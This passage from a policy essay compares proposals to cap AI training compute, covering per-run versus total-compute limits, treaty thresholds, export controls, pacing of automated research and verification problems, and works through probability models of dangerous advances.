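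Any single measure leaves gaps that a developer could use to stay outside a law, so Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough. Data that people write by hand, for example, can cost a great deal without using any compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. Skadden describes New York's law as requiring both more than $100 million in compute costs and 10^26 operations, though Bot Mutiny does not mention the cost requirement in its later summary of the statute. A law with both requirements would stop covering models trained with the same amount of compute once cheaper chips brought their cost below $100 million.

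## Limits on run size and on total compute

The laws in the previous section let developers train models of any size, as long as they accept the duties that follow. Other proposals would set a limit on compute that nobody may exceed. These go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Most of the detailed proposals limit the size of a single training run. That makes sense if the danger comes from scale, but if it comes from rare lucky draws, a limit on total compute reduces it more, because it reduces the number of draws.

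### What the proposals would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numerical limits. The strictest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025).

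| Proposal | Largest training run | Highest processing speed | Where licensing or monitoring starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | No fixed limit | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No fixed limit | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second |
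| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |

The $270 million run, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is 120 times the first limit and 12 times the second. Under the other two limits, it could be eight times as large.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2025 methods to be safe, and want some margin for better methods. Their lower limit for post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't stop people from using those models, but it could stop people from greatly improving them.

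Hardware limits make cheating slow. Under the same draft treaty, any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 chips would take two years at peak speed, and eight years at the 25% of peak assumed earlier. A cluster at the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would need just over three years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre applies a speed limit to models in use, to stop them from operating too quickly.

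None of the four gives a figure for a developer's total R&D compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on that total and a progressive tax below the cap. It also proposes a limit on individual runs as a safeguard against evasion.

### Fewer runs or smaller runs

Suppose developers have 10^27 FLOP in total for a year, and a rule caps each run at 10^25. They can then make 100 runs. If each has an independent 2% chance of producing a dangerous advance, the chance of at least one is

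1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Cutting the total to 10^26 FLOP leaves ten runs and lowers the chance to 18%.

Now suppose the advance requires a single run of 10^26 FLOP. The cap of 10^25 per run prevents it, however many runs developers make. A cap of 10^26 on total compute would not prevent it, because a developer could put all of it into one run. A limit on total compute therefore makes more sense under the lottery view, and a limit on run size makes more sense under the milestone view.

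Most real dangers probably lie between these extremes, with a chance that rises with the size of the run. Let the chance be proportional to C^k, where C is the compute per run, and keep it at 2% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. If developers spend everything on runs at the cap, the expected number of dangerous advances is proportional to

total compute × (cap per run)^(k − 1)

The table shows the chance of at least one advance after a tenfold cut in either limit. Before the cut, that chance is 87% in every row.

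| How the chance depends on run size | Cap per run cut to 10^24 | Total cut to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 0) | Almost 100% | 18% |
| With the square root of compute (k = 1/2) | 99.8% | 18% |
| In proportion to compute (k = 1) | 86% | 18% |
| With the square of compute (k = 2) | 18% | 18% |

Lowering the cap per run helps only if the chance rises more than proportionally with size. If it rises less than that, a lower cap can backfire by pushing developers from a few large runs to many small ones.

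The right value of k probably depends on the kind of danger. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. An ability that requires long tasks should therefore appear at a fairly definite size for a given recipe, so k is high near that size. k may be close to zero for the discovery of a better recipe, because researchers can find many good ideas in small runs.

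### Draws that are not independent

The 87% figure also holds only if the runs succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods can produce the advance, and that if they can, each run has a 10% chance of success. A single run still has a 2% chance, but the chance of at least one success is now 20% with 100 runs and 13% with ten, so the tenfold cut in total compute lowers the chance by much less.

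Developers can also respond to a cap by dropping duplicates. If the 100 runs consist of ten variants of each of ten ideas, and all variants of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 18% before the cap. A developer limited to ten runs can try each idea once and still have an 18% chance.

Both kinds of cap also weaken with time. Under a total cap of 10^26 FLOP a year, developers will have made 100 runs after ten years, and the chance of a dangerous advance returns to 87%. A cap on run size, like a fixed legal threshold, weakens as training recipes improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, an advance that needs 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^25 in about two years.

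### Ideas that cost little to find

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the original paper for each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the $270 million run. About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

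These estimates leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger sizes. Even if 99 failures of the same size had preceded the transformer, the total would be only 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about $9,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier. A cap on total compute would have to be extremely tight to prevent such discoveries. A cap might have more effect on future discoveries. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if this growth continued.

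A cap on run size does even less to stop the search. The company with $270 million could run its thousand experiments, at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP each, under any of the four limits on training runs. It might find something like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, but it could not use the discovery fully until the cap ended.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as compute. They worry about steady improvement, sudden leaps such as the transformer, and new approaches that need far less compute than today's. Under their treaty, each of the thousand experiments would need approval in advance and could use only techniques on an approved list. A large hyperparameter search would also count as a training run. By contrast, if people train several models and discard most of them, Aguirre would not count the discarded ones towards the cap.

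### Export controls

Controls on chip exports limit how much compute a rival country can buy, and so reduce its number of draws. A rival left with a tenth as many draws as the leader has a 1 in 11 chance of making the best one if all the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, whether the tail is thin or heavy. Ten such rivals would together have an even chance of making it. On the milestone view, the rival is only delayed. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches the leader's present scale after about 20 months.

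Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for most of this work. Epoch AI puts more weight on compute, pointing out that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of it. Both could be right if researchers need few chips to find an idea but many to show that it works.

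A rival can also copy the leader's successful ideas without finding its own. Export controls do little to prevent this, but they still limit the size of the model in which the rival can use a copied idea. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese companies not to narrow much over two or three years, but notes that Chinese companies may get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

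### Pacing automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a conditional version. The government would decide in advance which automated research activities pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer.

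AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests minimum allocations of compute, which the government would adjust as it measures the capabilities of frontier models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute a company uses for safety cannot be used to advance the frontier. Such a rule therefore limits total research compute, with the limit expressed as a share.

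The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. Halving a company's research compute would then slow its research by only about 29%. The model also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so growth would cancel the cut within half a year. To hold research compute steady, the share of compute permitted for research would have to halve every six months.

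Another option from the AI Futures Project is to cap the capability of the models that companies use to automate research. This limits how large an advance each run is likely to produce, rather than the number of runs. If better AI researchers raised the chance of a dangerous advance from 2% to 4% per run, the chance of at least one such advance in ten runs would rise from 18% to 34%. A compute cap alone would not address that increase.

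Any limit on research compute requires someone to know how companies use their chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how they divide compute among research activities. Governments would collect the figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Companies would first have to build systems that classify each use of compute. Reinforcement learning could be hard to classify, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers.

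If the reports also gave the number and size of runs, regulators could see which limit would have more effect. A cap on run size would constrain a company that uses most of its research compute on one enormous run, but it would barely affect one that spreads that compute over thousands of experiments.

### Objections and replies

Limits could harm ordinary research. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns that use small AI models. Every campaign needed less compute than common legitimate work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls. Limits low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop the legitimate work too.

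The treaty proposals target much larger systems. Scher and colleagues would not restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP, which cost less than about $22,500 at the earlier prices, and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But this reply weakens if better training recipes force the cap down towards 10^22 FLOP. Their proposed restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but would directly limit what some scientists may study, which they call unfortunate but necessary.

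Low caps are harder to verify than high ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods can find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more, unless someone hides them. Below that size, detection gets much harder. This threshold rests on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. At 25% of peak speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a year. That is less than a tenth of one run at 10^27 FLOP, but nearly eight runs at 10^25 and nearly eighty at 10^24. Hidden sites matter most if the lottery view is right. If each run at 10^25 had a 2% chance of producing a dangerous advance, for example, a single hidden site would have about a 15% chance of producing one each year.

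Counting compute on the chips themselves would help, particularly with a cap on total use. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years for them to be used widely enough. One reply is that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. International nuclear inspections work on the same principle. Until such chips exist, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with physical access to the data centres.

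Slower progress would also delay benefits such as economic growth and new cures, so IFP argues that pacing should apply only when specific dangers appear. Even with pacing, research might improve AI much faster than it does today, while more compute went to using existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they accept that risk and a larger loss of benefits because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller has less reason to agree.

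A cap's effect also depends on what happens when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities: progress resumes at its old rate, or developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. A cap on run size makes catching up more likely, because small experiments continue and their results accumulate. In the earlier example, an idea's compute multiplier grows in proportion to C^0.25. If a government raised the cap from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP in one step, developers would gain 100 times the compute and a multiplier about three times as large, for a combined jump of about 316-fold. Raising the cap in small steps would spread out that jump, and limiting total research compute before then would leave developers with fewer such ideas to scale up.
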